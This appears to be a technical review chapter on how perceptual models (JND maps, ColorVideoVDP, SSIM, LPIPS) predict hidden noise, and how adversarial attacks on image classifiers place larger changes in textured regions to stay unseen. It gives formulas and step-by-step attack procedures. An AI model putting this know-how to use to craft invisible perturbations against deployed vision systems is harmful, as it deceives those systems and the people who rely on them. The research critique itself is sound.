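Threshold laws describe one pattern on one background at a time, but hiding noise in a photograph requires a prediction for every part of the image. Two kinds of computer model make these predictions. A just noticeable difference (JND) map uses only the clean photograph to estimate the largest change at each pixel that stays unseen. A visual difference predictor compares the clean photograph with an altered copy and estimates how visible the difference is. Attack papers often report general similarity scores such as PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS instead.

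### How a JND map sets a limit for each pixel

Fernandez and colleagues built a JND map into active indexing, a method that slightly alters a photograph before its release so that a search engine can recognise later copies. The method changes the pixels by gradient descent through a neural network, much as an adversarial attack does, and the map limits how much each pixel may change.

It has two terms. The luminance term A is the Chou-Li curve, which depends on the average brightness around the pixel. The contrast-masking term M depends on how sharply brightness changes there:

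M = 0.115 · 16 · G^2.4 / (G² + 26²)

G is the gradient magnitude, √(Gx² + Gy²). A Sobel filter calculates Gx by comparing the pixels to the right with those to the left, and Gy by comparing the pixels above with those below. The map then combines the two terms:

H = A + M − 0.3 · min(A, M)

Dark surroundings and texture both raise the threshold, but their effects overlap, so the rule adds them and subtracts 30% of the smaller one. Chou and Li's original model used only the larger effect. According to Wu and colleagues, the overlap rule came from Yang et al. in 2005, with 25% instead of 30%.

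Suppose two pixels have the same surrounding brightness, level 128. The first is on a plain wall. The second is in gravel, on the slope between a light pebble and a dark gap, where the pixel on its right is 21 levels brighter than the pixel on its left. This is the steepest slope in stripes with 30% contrast that repeat every 10 pixels, so it matches the gravel in the earlier calculation. The usual Sobel filter adds up three rows with weights 1, 2 and 1, which turns a difference of 21 into a gradient of 84.

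| | Plain wall | Gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient G | 0 | 84 |
| Luminance term A | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Contrast-masking term M | 0 | 9.9 |
| Overlap subtracted | 0 | 0.9 |
| Threshold H | 3.0 levels | 12.0 levels |

The map's limit is four times as high on the gravel as on the wall. The rough calculation from grating experiments gave about 3 levels on a flat field and 22 on gravel, so the two methods give similar limits for the wall, but the map's limit for the gravel is lower.

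The contrast term explains some of that caution. It has the same form as Legge and Foley's formula for the response of a visual filter, including the exponents of 2.4 and 2. In their model, this response makes the threshold rise roughly as the 0.6 power of contrast. Wu and colleagues instead fitted the curve directly to measured thresholds, so the map's threshold rises only as the 0.4 power for very steep gradients. Doubling the gradient from 100 to 200 raises M from 10.9 to 15.1 levels, whereas a straight line, 0.115 · G, would give 23 levels at 200. Wu and colleagues chose a curve that flattens because the straight line had set the threshold too high at strong edges.

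The scale of the gradient matters even more. Wu and colleagues used a filter that averages its inputs, so a sharp step of 21 levels gives a gradient of 21. The usual Sobel filter gives 84 for the same step, and Fernandez and colleagues kept the constants 16 and 26. With the averaging filter, M for the gravel pixel falls from 9.9 to about 2.5 levels and the threshold falls from 12 to 4.7. Two programs that use the same formula with different filters can therefore differ by a factor of two and a half in their estimates of how much noise the gravel hides.

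Calculating the threshold from each pixel's own gradient also makes the map patchy. Brightness peaks at the top of a rounded pebble, so the gradient there is close to zero and the threshold drops back towards 3 levels, even though the surrounding texture is strong. Masking in the eye continues there because inhibition reaches across one or two cycles of the pattern.

### From threshold to perturbation

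To apply the map, Fernandez and colleagues write the altered image as

I = I₀ + α · H · tanh(δ)

where I₀ is the original, δ is the pattern that the optimiser adjusts, and α sets the overall strength. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so a pixel can't move by more than α · H. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, points out that the program computes H once, from the original, so the optimiser never has to differentiate through it.

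For colour images, the method multiplies H by 0.24 for red, 0.12 for green and 0.63 for blue. These factors are inversely proportional to each channel's contribution to brightness, so each channel can change the brightness by the same amount, 0.072 · H. At the default strength of 3, changing all three channels in the same direction changes the brightness by up to 0.65 · H, about two-thirds of the threshold. Blue can then change by about 6 levels on the wall and 23 on the gravel, and green by about 1 and 4.

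The factors control only brightness. If red goes up while green and blue go down, the brightness may hardly change but the hue does, and the map has no separate threshold for hue changes. Since grey texture hides colour changes poorly, the map probably allows too much colour noise on grey gravel.

Fernandez and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary L-infinity limit on one photograph. They measured the size of each perturbation by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 20 · log₁₀(255 / r) decibels, where r is the root-mean-square (RMS) change in pixel levels. A higher PSNR therefore means a smaller change. With a limit of 4 levels, the PSNR was 36.4 dB, which corresponds to an RMS change of 3.9 levels, so nearly every channel changed by the maximum amount. With the map, the PSNR was 34.4 dB, an RMS change of 4.9 levels, and the largest change was 23 levels. The second perturbation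 had larger maximum and RMS changes, but they found it much less perceptible, judging by eye without a panel of observers.

Wu and colleagues used five JND models to distribute random noise across copies of a photograph, one model per copy. They adjusted the noise so that all five copies had a PSNR of 27.72 dB, an RMS change of about 10.5 levels. Twenty-six people compared each copy with the original and scored how much better the original looked, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 3 (far better). The average score was 1.13 for Chou and Li's model, 1.38 for Yang's and 0.34 for Wu's own, which also raises the threshold where the texture is disorderly. In the Chou-Li and Yang versions, the noise was visible in smooth regions.

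So moving noise within an image can make a change of more than 10 levels hard to notice, and the choice of model matters. But the test used only one photograph, and the winning model was the testers' own. The five models tested did not include the map used in active indexing, which combines the Chou-Li luminance curve, Wu's contrast term and Yang's overlap rule, but leaves out the measure of disorder that distinguished the winner.

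### What watermarking adds to the evidence

A digital watermark is a hidden message in an image, for example one that marks it as AI-generated. Watermark designers, like attackers, want their changes to go unnoticed, and several have adopted JND maps. In *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) first train a network to embed messages that survive cropping and compression, without limiting how visible the watermark is. They then train it further, using a JND map to hide the watermark.

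The clearest comparison comes from *CASIAL* (2026), which tested a watermark with and without a JND map at almost the same PSNR. It also reports two other similarity scores, SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows in two pictures, and is 1 if the pictures are identical. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to the two pictures, and is 0 if the pictures are identical.

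| | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without JND map | 40.79 dB | 0.9673 | 0.0202 |
| With JND map | 40.82 dB | 0.9779 | 0.0074 |

Without the map, the network put strong changes in smooth backgrounds. Adding the map moved them to places where people tolerate them better. PSNR did not change, but the distance from a perfect SSIM shrank by about a third and LPIPS fell by nearly two-thirds.

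*Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) found that a network trained only to keep pixel differences small reached high PSNR and SSIM but still left visible artefacts. Two common remedies, a second network trained to spot altered images and a penalty based on LPIPS, reduced the artefacts only at weights that made the message harder to recover. A just-noticeable-difference (JND) map removed much of the visible damage at similar PSNR and SSIM, without making the message harder to recover.

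Simpler masks exist too. *NAWE* (2026) drops the brightness term and uses only the local variance σ² of the pixel values:

mask = (σ² + γ · 40²) / (σ² + 40²)

On a plain surface, the variance is zero and the mask equals γ, a number between 0 and 1. In very strong texture, the mask approaches 1. If γ is 0.25, strong texture gets at most four times as much watermark as a flat wall. *NAWE* then rescales the mask to an RMS value of 1, so texture in one part of a photograph reduces the noise in the smooth parts.

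All these masks use formulas chosen by hand. The alternative is to learn thresholds from people's judgments, but Liu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *The First Comprehensive Dataset with Multiple Distortion Types for Visual Just-Noticeable Differences*, point out that earlier datasets contained only compression damage. A model trained on compression damage, such as blurred edges and blocky skies, has had no examples of added noise and may set poor thresholds for it.

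### ColorVideoVDP, step by step

A JND map does not account for the screen, the viewing distance or how fine the noise is. ColorVideoVDP, the visual difference predictor by Mantiuk and colleagues, accounts for all three. It processes the clean and altered pictures in the same way and compares them near the end. For still images, it skips the stages that deal with flicker.

A display model first converts pixel values to light and pixels to degrees of visual angle. The program then splits the light into luminance, red-green and yellow-violet channels.

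It then separates each channel into frequency bands with a Laplacian pyramid. The program blurs the picture and subtracts the blurred version from the original, which leaves the finest detail. It then shrinks the blurred version and repeats the process to get each coarser band. It divides each band by the local luminance to convert it to contrast. Unlike Watson and Solomon's model, this one doesn't separate orientations, because that would take too much computation.

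The fourth step multiplies the contrast in each band by the eye's sensitivity to that band, which is calculated with the castleCSF model. A result of C′ = 1 means the pattern would be just visible on a plain background. Sensitivity depends on the local luminance, so this step also accounts for luminance masking.

The masking step gives the visible difference at each position in a band:

D = |C′_test − C′_ref|^p / (1 + C_mask)

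C′_test is the contrast from the altered picture, C′_ref is the contrast from the clean one, and p is 2.264. If there is no texture, C_mask is 0, and a difference of one threshold gives D = 1. The program calculates C_mask at each position by taking the smaller of the two contrasts, raising it to a power (1.303 for luminance), averaging the result over the neighbourhood and adding a weighted contribution from the other channels. Using the smaller contrast prevents noise from masking itself. For example, a clear sky has almost no contrast in the original picture, so C_mask stays near zero there however strong the noise is.

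The 8-level noise between 4 and 8 cpd in the earlier example has roughly 2.8 times its flat-field threshold contrast. On the plain sky, its D is 2.8^2.264, or about 10. If the luminance channel has a masking weight of 1, gravel with a contrast 30 times the threshold produces a masking signal of 30^1.303, or about 84. This lowers D to about 0.12, well below the visible range.

The formula also implies a masking exponent of 1.303 / 2.264, or 0.58. For strong texture, D stays at 1 if the difference grows as the masker's contrast raised to that power. Legge's average exponent for gratings at 2 cpd was 0.59. Mantiuk and colleagues fitted 1.303 and 2.264 to people's judgments of damaged images and videos rather than to grating thresholds, so the agreement is good evidence that ordinary masking affects how people judge pictures.

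The fitted weights between channels also match the laboratory finding that colour masks luminance far more than luminance masks colour. To illustrate this, Mantiuk and colleagues add light-dark, red-green and yellow-violet versions of a 4 cpd grating to a picture. All three are equally visible on a plain grey bar, but in the textured area the red-green version is more visible than the light-dark one, as the program predicts. Without its masking stage, the program overestimates how visible the gratings are in texture.

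Finally, the program combines D over all positions, bands and channels into one quality score. Identical pictures score 10, and a drop of 1 means that 75% of people would pick the better picture in a direct comparison.

### A quality score is not a detection test

The final score can be excellent even when noise is visible. With the fitted constants, noise exactly at threshold everywhere in one luminance band lowers the score from 10 to about 9.97. An image can score 9.9 with noise at nearly twice its threshold contrast over the whole picture. People who flip between the original and the noisy version could see this noise, although few would say that it spoils the image.

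Averaging adds to the problem. The program squares D, averages the squares over the positions in a band and takes the square root. If noise is visible in only a tenth of the picture, the result is √0.1, or about 32%, of what it would be if the same noise were visible everywhere. Winkler and Süsstrunk found that people look for the spot where noise is easiest to see, so the largest D in the picture is more informative about detection than the average.

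ColorVideoVDP can also produce a map of the visible difference at each position, but Mantiuk and colleagues never trained it to make these maps accurate. They warn that the program leaves out glare inside the eye, the effect of attention, and the dip in threshold that a faint masker causes. Watson and Solomon's masking formula does produce this dip and has worked well on some threshold data, but when Mantiuk and colleagues used it in place of their own, it predicted quality ratings less well. The model that best predicts whether people detect a change may therefore not be the best at predicting how much it bothers them.

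A JND map is easier to use when designing a perturbation because it sets the limits before any noise exists, whereas a predictor can only assess a finished pair of images. A predictor can still guide a search, since Mantiuk and colleagues made every step of theirs differentiable, but when they used it to reconstruct images, the search worked less well if the starting image contained random noise. Each prediction also applies to only one screen at one viewing distance.

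### Do the usual metrics respond to masking?

Hammou and colleagues tested their 34 metrics the way a vision laboratory tests people. The reference picture contained a masker, either a striped grating or random noise, and the test picture contained the same masker plus a Gabor patch. They varied the contrast of the masker and the patch, then compared each metric's output with thresholds measured in people. The simulated screen had a peak of 100 candelas per square metre and about 60 pixels per degree, and most patterns had a mean luminance close to mid-grey.

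To compute their alignment score, the researchers record the metric's output for each masker, with the patch at its human threshold and at several multiples of that threshold. The score is the correlation between the output and the multiple. If the metric reproduces masking, a patch at twice its threshold gives the same output on a faint masker as on a strong one. The output then depends only on the multiple, so the correlation is close to 1.

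| Metric | No masker | Grating masker | Noise masker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (luminance only) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| LPIPS-Alex | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| LPIPS-VGG | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

PSNR is a useful baseline because it depends only on the size of the change, so it can't reflect masking. It still scores about 0.45 because a patch at twice the threshold is always a larger change than a patch at the threshold, whatever the masker. A metric that scores near 0.45 therefore reflects practically no masking, and SSIM scores barely higher than that with a grating as the masker.

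Hammou and colleagues say that SSIM shows little sensitivity to masking, but in the watermark comparison it did improve when noise moved into texture. Its formula explains both results. For noise unrelated to the picture, the part of SSIM that matters is

(2s² + c) / (2s² + n² + c)

where s is the standard deviation of the texture in pixel levels, n is that of the noise, and c is a constant, usually about 58.5, that prevents division by very small numbers. Noise of 8 levels gives 0.48 on a plain wall. On gravel with a contrast of 30%, where s is about 13, it gives 0.86. So SSIM responds to texture in the right direction, but too weakly. To produce the same drop in SSIM, noise on this gravel has to be about 2.6 times as strong as on the wall, whereas the grating experiments suggest that people's threshold rises six to eight times. In fainter texture, the constant c outweighs the texture and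 the effect nearly disappears.

Another fault of SSIM is that it responds most to the finest patterns and too little to the medium-scale ones that people see best, which is why it scores only 0.06 without a masker. An attack made of coarse blotches can get a better SSIM than one made of fine grain, even if the blotches are easier to see. SSIM would therefore understate how visible attacks on robust networks are, because their perturbations tend to be coarser. MS-SSIM largely corrects this fault by repeating the comparison on shrunken copies of the picture.

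LPIPS does much better with maskers, although it wasn't trained on masking data. The version based on AlexNet, an early image classifier, reproduces the dip that a faint matching grating causes, but at higher contrasts than in people. Learning from data doesn't guarantee good masking scores, though. TOPIQ, a newer learned metric, scores about 0.10 with either masker, and adding a transformer network to ColorVideoVDP cut its scores to 0.30 and 0.10.

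ColorVideoVDP scores no better than SSIM when the masker is noise, perhaps partly because of its exponent of 0.58. That value suits gratings, but thresholds in random noise rise roughly in proportion to the noise, so the program would underestimate how much a strong noisy texture hides. Its score of 0.89 without a masker is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because Hammou and colleagues took the human thresholds for that test from castleCSF, the same model that the program uses. HDR-VDP-3 has the best balance of scores among the metrics in the table.

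All 34 metrics failed on contrast constancy, but in different ways. PSNR treats equal contrasts alike at every frequency, which is right for strong patterns but wrong for faint ones. Metrics that weight each frequency by the eye's sensitivity, including both visual difference predictors in the table, do so even for strong patterns, so they underestimate how strong high-contrast fine grain looks. Others, such as LPIPS-VGG, gave erratic results.

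### What a good score can show about hidden noise

Suppose that random noise of 8 levels covers only the sky in a photograph, and that the sky is plain and fills a tenth of the picture. Now suppose that the same noise instead covers only a patch of gravel that also fills a tenth of the picture.

| Noise of 8 levels on a tenth of the picture | PSNR | SSIM | Visible at 60 pixels per degree? |
|---|---|---|---|
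| On plain sky | 40.1 dB | 0.95 | yes |
| On gravel | 40.1 dB | 0.99 | probably not |

The PSNR is the same for both and seems acceptable. A very high PSNR limits the total amount of noise, but that noise may still be concentrated in one place. At 48 dB, the RMS change is about one level. If the whole change is spread evenly over a thousandth of the pixels, each of them changes by about 32 levels.

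SSIM separates the two cases, but the noise in that sky is plainly visible at 0.95, a score that would count as good in most papers. SSIM is more useful for comparing two perturbations of the same photograph with similar grain and equal PSNR. If one has a clearly higher SSIM, its noise probably sits in busier regions, though they may not be busy enough to hide it.

LPIPS is the best of the three for that comparison. It seems less reliable for deciding whether faint noise is visible at all, since it scored 0.39 without a masker. At the small distortions Fernandez and colleagues used, LPIPS captured masking less well than their handcrafted map. Hammou and colleagues tested LPIPS on Gabor patches, not on adversarial noise. Its scores for adversarial noise need particular care because LPIPS relies on the responses of image classifiers, and adversarial noise is designed to disturb such responses.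 The score could overstate the visible change if the attack also disturbs the network inside LPIPS, or understate it if the attacker has used LPIPS as a constraint and found changes it misses.

All three scores stay the same when the viewer moves closer or enlarges the picture, although the noise may become visible. Researchers who use them as evidence that noise is hidden should at least report the viewing conditions and the score for the smoothest region. They should also check the scores against what people see, because none of the three has a threshold that separates visible noise from invisible noise.

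## How do attacks place larger changes in textured regions?

If an attack uses the same limit for every pixel, its noise in a photograph of sky and gravel will either be visible on the sky or be much weaker than the gravel could hide. Several attacks avoid this by basing each pixel's limit, or the penalty for changing it, on the surrounding texture.

### Limits and costs

Suppose that a program gives each pixel i a number mᵢ, which is large in texture and small on smooth surfaces. An attack can use it to set a limit, so that pixel i may change by at most ε · mᵢ. As with a uniform limit, the best move is to push every pixel as far as it may go:

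δᵢ = ε · mᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient at the pixel. A sign-based attack needs only one extra multiplication per pixel.

The other option is to limit the weighted total of the changes, Σ |δᵢ| / mᵢ. Using one unit of this total on pixel i raises the loss by mᵢ · |gᵢ|. The attack raises the loss most by changing the pixels where this product is largest, so a few pixels can change a great deal while most stay the same.

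By the earlier rough estimate, noise between 4 and 8 cycles per degree becomes visible at about 3 levels on the sky and 22 on gravel. If the gradients are equally strong in both regions, an attack that stays at these thresholds raises the loss as much as a uniform change of 8 levels once gravel covers about 26% of the picture. With less gravel, the attacker has to accept either a weaker attack or visible noise.

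### Dividing by the local deviation

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, used a cost. They divide the change at each pixel by the standard deviation (SD) of the 3-by-3 window around it, and add up the results:

D = Σ |δᵢ| / SDᵢ

Take two windows with the same average brightness, level 128:

| Plain wall | Gravel |
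|---|---|
| 128, 127, 128 | 112, 140, 128 |
| 129, 128, 127 | 146, 128, 116 |
| 128, 129, 128 | 124, 108, 150 |

The standard deviation is 0.67 levels on the wall and 14.0 on the gravel. Dividing an 8-level change in the centre pixel by these values gives a weighted distortion of 12 on the wall and 0.57 on the gravel, 21 times less. The attack ranks pixels by gradient strength multiplied by standard deviation, so it ranks the gravel pixel higher even if the gradient at the wall pixel is ten times as strong (10 × 0.67 = 6.7, compared with 1 × 14.0 = 14.0).

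The attack is targeted, which means that it aims for one particular wrong class. In each round it does the following:

1. It calculates how each pixel affects the gap between the target's probability and the highest probability of any other class.
2. It multiplies that gradient by the pixel's standard deviation.
3. It changes the 20 pixels with the largest products by 0.01 of the pixel range, about 2.5 levels.
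4. It adds up the cost and stops if the total has reached the budget.

Luo and colleagues cite Legge and Foley's masking experiment as a reason for this linear rule, but thresholds in that experiment rose only as the 0.62 power of the masker's contrast. If the gravel's texture is 21 times as strong as the wall's, its threshold is at most 6.6 times as high. A budget that keeps a change on the wall just hidden would then allow a change on the gravel of about three times the gravel's threshold. The linear rule is more accurate for people who have no clean copy to compare with, since Sebastian and colleagues found that thresholds in that case rise roughly linearly with contrast.

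The rule makes the opposite error on very smooth surfaces. Lowering the deviation from 0.67 to 0.1 levels multiplies the penalty for a change by almost seven, although neither surface has enough contrast to mask much. This restricts the attacker without hiding the noise any better. The formula divides by zero where all nine pixels are identical. The attack never picks such a pixel, because the pixel's product in step 2 is zero. But Luo and colleagues report finite penalties for attacks that do change flat backgrounds, so their program must use a minimum deviation, which they don't give.

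A 3-by-3 window is also too small to measure coarse texture. In stripes with 30% contrast that repeat every 10 pixels, the deviation is about 8.6 levels on the slope between light and dark but only 1.6 at the brightest point. The penalty for the same change therefore varies fivefold within one stripe, even though the texture masks noise across the whole stripe.

Luo and colleagues tested their attack on 10,000 images each from MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. They ran every method until it succeeded, so they compared values of D rather than success rates. Their attack's average D was 44.78 on MNIST and 51.98 on CIFAR-10. The averages for the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels as much as possible, were 80.34 and 92.25. They took this as evidence that D reflects what people see, because JSMA's changes also looked the most obvious in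 their example pictures. But their attack was designed to keep D low, so its D should be low whether or not D matches human vision.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether attacked images still fooled the network after further damage, using a budget of 70 that they chose by eye. On CIFAR-10, 62% of their images still did after strong random noise, compared with 33% for JSMA and 22% for an iterated fast-gradient-sign attack. They attribute the higher rate to the wider probability gap. The test doesn't show how much the texture cost contributed, because the attack introduced both at once.

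A penalty on the sum of changes doesn't limit the change to any single pixel, so one pebble could turn white. An attacker can add a per-pixel limit with little loss of success, judging by *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), which tested attacks that limit the plain sum of all changes, without texture weights. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and image set, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate with every change capped at 32 levels or less. In some cases, a cap of 2 levels was enough.

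### Avoiding edges as well as flat surfaces

A single sharp edge can also produce a high standard deviation, but it hides noise less well than gravel does. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) designed a limit that prevents large changes at some edges. They wanted to change as few pixels as possible, and found that such attacks produce glaring dots unless the size of each change is limited.

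Their limit, which they call the σ-map, uses two deviations for each colour channel. One is the standard deviation of the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and the other is that of the pixel and the neighbours above and below. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the program takes the smaller deviation, calculates its square root σ, and allows only new values of the form

y = (1 + λσ) · x, with λ between −κ and κ

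where x is the original value and κ sets the overall strength.

Along a horizontal edge, brightness changes from top to bottom but not from left to right, so the smaller deviation is zero and the pixel cannot change. Croce and Hein show an example in which changes along such an edge are easy to spot, even when the new colours resemble those of nearby pixels. The rule still allows changes along diagonal edges. If a pixel at level 100 has neighbours at level 200 on its right and below it, both deviations are large, and with κ = 0.4 the pixel may change by about 17 levels.

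In the gravel window above, the deviations through the centre are 12.3 levels across and 13.2 down. With κ = 0.4, the limit is about 11 levels there and about 2.9 on the wall. The JND map for active indexing gave almost the same limits for similar surfaces, 12 and 3 levels. Croce and Hein took the square root to allow larger changes where the deviation is small. It also makes the limit grow as the 0.5 power of the deviation, which happens to be much closer to the exponent of 0.6 measured with gratings than the exponent of 1 in Luo's linear rule.

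In colour images, all three channels of a pixel share the same λ, so the pixel mostly gets brighter or darker and roughly keeps its colour. That should help on grey gravel, which masks changes in brightness much better than changes in colour. Because the rule multiplies by x, a dark pixel at level 32 can change only a quarter as much as a brighter one at level 128 with the same local deviation, whereas the Chou-Li curve allows larger changes in dark areas.

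Croce and Hein used the σ-map in two attacks. σ-PGD is a version of PGD that changes a fixed number of pixels. σ-CornerSearch needs only the network's outputs. It tests single-pixel changes and then combines the most promising ones. They measured accuracy under attack on 500 images from each set:

| | MNIST, up to 50 pixels, κ = 0.8 | CIFAR-10, up to 100 pixels, κ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean test images | 99.2% | 88.4% |
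| Accuracy under σ-PGD | 49.2% | 27.6% |
| Accuracy under σ-CornerSearch | 80.4% | 52.4% |

Croce and Hein give a success rate of 50–70% on standard models. This range fits σ-PGD, which fooled the network on about 50% of the digits and 69% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly. The figures for σ-CornerSearch are about 19% and 41%. The 50–70% therefore comes from the attack that is easier to see at the same κ. σ-PGD is more visible partly because it always changes as many pixels as it is allowed to and can push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions.

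The CIFAR-10 setting allows a pixel to change by up to 27% of its value, which is 70 levels for a white pixel beside two black ones. Many of these changes would exceed an L-infinity limit of 8 levels, but each attack changes at most a tenth of the image.

Dong, Chen and colleagues replaced the σ-map with a learned one in *GreedyFool*, because the σ-map depends only on a 3-by-3 patch, regardless of what the picture shows. They trained one network to distinguish noisy pictures from clean ones, and another to place random noise of up to 8 levels where the first would fail to detect it. The attack then excludes the 30% of pixels where, according to the map, noise would be most noticeable. On ImageNet, with at most 1,000 changed pixels and a limit of 10 levels, it fooled the classifier on 85.6% of images, compared with 28.4% for σ-PGD. But the map shows where a network fails to detect noise, and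 that network was not trained on human judgments.

### Switching texture on and smooth areas off

Göpfert and colleagues multiply each step of an iterated sign attack by a strength map, which applies per-pixel limits directly. They first checked that attacks still work when confined to part of a picture. Using random maps with 43%, 14% and 4% of the full strength, they made a network classify a picture as a slug with more than 99% confidence after 14, 17 and 86 steps, respectively. An attack that uses fewer pixels has to change each one more, so a random map makes the changes easier to see.

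They then based the map on local entropy. The program converts the picture to grey, counts how often each grey value occurs around a pixel, and calculates

S = −Σ p · log p

where p is the share of pixels with a given value. A plain surface has few grey values and a low S, while gravel has many and a high S. In the main experiment, pixels with S above 4.2 received the full step and all others received none.

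Göpfert and colleagues tested the ordinary and the entropy-based attack on 80 ImageNet photographs, using Inception v3, a standard image classifier. They chose settings that let both attacks reach the target class with 99% certainty on every image, so the 100% success rate was a condition of the experiment rather than a finding. They set the L-infinity limit to the whole pixel range, which left the number of steps (up to 1,000, of about one level each) as the only restriction on the changes. They compared the two attacks in a study with 35 people.

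Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the grey values are. If every grey level counts separately, a faintly mottled wall or a smooth evening sky with 20 neighbouring levels scores the same as gravel with 20 levels spread from dark to light, even though gravel can hide far more noise. The on-off switch is also a problem, because a pixel with entropy just above 4.2 gets the same step as one in the roughest part of the picture.

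Some artefacts remained, particularly around strong edges. This may be because the region around a pixel can extend across an edge, so a smooth strip of sky next to a tree has high entropy. Göpfert and colleagues suggest adjusting the outline of the map to reduce the effect.

### Making the noise as smooth as the picture

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, changed the shape of the noise instead of its limit. Their program links each pixel to its neighbours and makes the link strong when the two have similar colours. Given a raw perturbation z, it looks for a smoothed one, r, that minimises

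(α/2) · Σ wᵢⱼ · (rᵢ − rⱼ)² + (1 − α) · Σ (rᵢ − zᵢ)²

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between pixels i and j. This leaves out a scaling factor in the original. The first sum penalises different changes at strongly linked pixels, and the second keeps r close to z. For photographs, α was 0.997. On a plain wall all the links are strong, so neighbouring pixels change together. In gravel many links are weak and the noise stays rough. At the outline of a roof the links break, and the change can jump from one side to the other.

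On the wall, smoothing removes the fine grain and leaves gradual changes. People are poor at seeing very gradual changes, so a slight brightening of a whole sky would be hard to notice. But smoothing could also make the noise more visible, because at 60 pixels per degree, patterns 15 to 30 pixels wide are easier to see than fine grain of the same contrast.

The smoothing can run inside any gradient attack. Zhang and colleagues added it to PGD with an L2 limit and to Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that succeeds. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks. These are the results for Inception v3, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

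| Attack | Success rate | Average L2 norm | RMS change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 4.91 | 2.4 levels |
| Carlini-Wagner, smoothed | 99% | 3.00 | 1.5 levels |
| PGD | 100% | 1.80 | 0.9 levels |
| PGD, smoothed | 96% | 2.10 | 1.0 level |

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the smoothed Carlini-Wagner attack needed less noise than the original, since smoothing adds a constraint. But ordinary PGD needed less than either, so the noise found by their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack was far from the smallest possible. They suspect the optimiser was the cause. With PGD, smoothing raised the norm of the noise and lowered the success rate, as expected.

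Smoothing lowered the success rates of both attacks against a network trained on images attacked with a single gradient step. The Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate fell from 95% of photographs to 75%, and PGD's fell from 100% to 69%. Pictures with large flat areas seem to be the hardest for smoothed attacks, because the pixels in each area must change together, which limits the changes an attack can make. Zhang and colleagues show a photograph of stripes as one of their worst cases, which fits this explanation.

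One way to look for leftover noise is to subtract the local average from each pixel and divide the result by a mixture of the local and overall standard deviations. This exaggerates faint detail on smooth surfaces. In one example, it made the noise of several ordinary attacks visible but not that of a smoothed attack.

### JND maps as limits

*AdvJND* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) uses the relative differences between pixels in a JND map, rather than using the map's values directly as limits. Its program squares the map, so that high thresholds stand out more from low ones. The squared values are only about a thousandth of the pixel range, and changes that small would rarely fool a network, so the program rescales the values to make the largest equal the budget ε. It then cuts every limit below ε/2 to a quarter.

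Suppose the map gives a threshold of 3 levels on a wall and 12 on gravel, and ε is 0.2, or 51 levels. If the gravel has the highest threshold in the picture, its limit is 51 levels. The wall's limit is a sixteenth of that, or 3.2 levels, which the last step reduces to 0.8. The gravel can therefore change by more than four times its threshold, and the wall by about a quarter of its threshold.

If the same picture also contains a black doorway with a threshold of 20 levels, the gravel's limit falls to 18.4 levels, which is below ε/2, so the program cuts it to 4.6. The doorway therefore lowers the gravel's limit by a factor of 11 without making the gravel's noise more visible. Fernandez, by contrast, multiplies the JND map by a fixed strength, so one part of a picture doesn't affect the limit in another.

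The texture rules differ widely in how they treat the same wall and similar gravel:

| Rule | Limit on wall | Limit on gravel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from grating thresholds | 3 levels | 22 levels | 7 |
| JND map for active indexing | 3 levels | 12 levels | 4 |
| Luo and colleagues, changes of equal cost | no fixed limit | no fixed limit | 21 |
| Croce and Hein, κ = 0.4 | 2.9 levels | 11 levels | 4 |
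| *AdvJND*, ε = 0.2, no darker area | 0.8 levels | 51 levels | 64 |

AdvJND can be added to the fast gradient sign method or its iterated version. With ε at 0.2, it reduced the attacks' success by different amounts on three image sets. The figures are the networks' accuracy under attack, so lower is better for the attacker:

| Attack | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | MiniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 83.4% | 97.8% |
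| Single step | 12.9% | 9.0% | 43.6% |
| Single step with AdvJND | 29.5% | 9.2% | 58.5% |
| Iterated | 5.7% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| Iterated with AdvJND | 16.6% | 7.5% | 2.4% |

The map made the iterated attack noticeably weaker on FashionMNIST, which consists of small pictures of clothes on plain backgrounds and so offers little texture. It made almost no difference on MiniImageNet, a set of 1,925 ordinary photographs.

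At equal ε, the AdvJND pictures are bound to look cleaner because most of their pixels change far less. A better comparison uses pictures that look about equally clean. The iterated attack at ε = 0.01 (about 2.5 levels) produced pictures that looked similar to those of AdvJND at ε = 0.2, and AdvJND fooled the network more often. This suggests that texture can hide changes far above the usual budgets, but the researchers judged the similarity by eye from a few example pictures.

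*Improving the invisibility of adversarial examples with perceptually adaptive perturbation* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a later attack, the Perceptual Sensitive Attack (PS Attack), which brings any change that exceeds its JND limit back within it. A visual coefficient adjusts the strength of the map, so the attacker can trade invisibility for transferability, the ability to fool networks other than the one used to design the noise. Compared with leading transferable attacks, PS Attack lowered LPIPS by 8% on average while keeping their attack strength. This gain is modest compared with the one in *CASIAL*'s watermark comparison, where adding a JND map cut LPIPS by nearly two-thirds.

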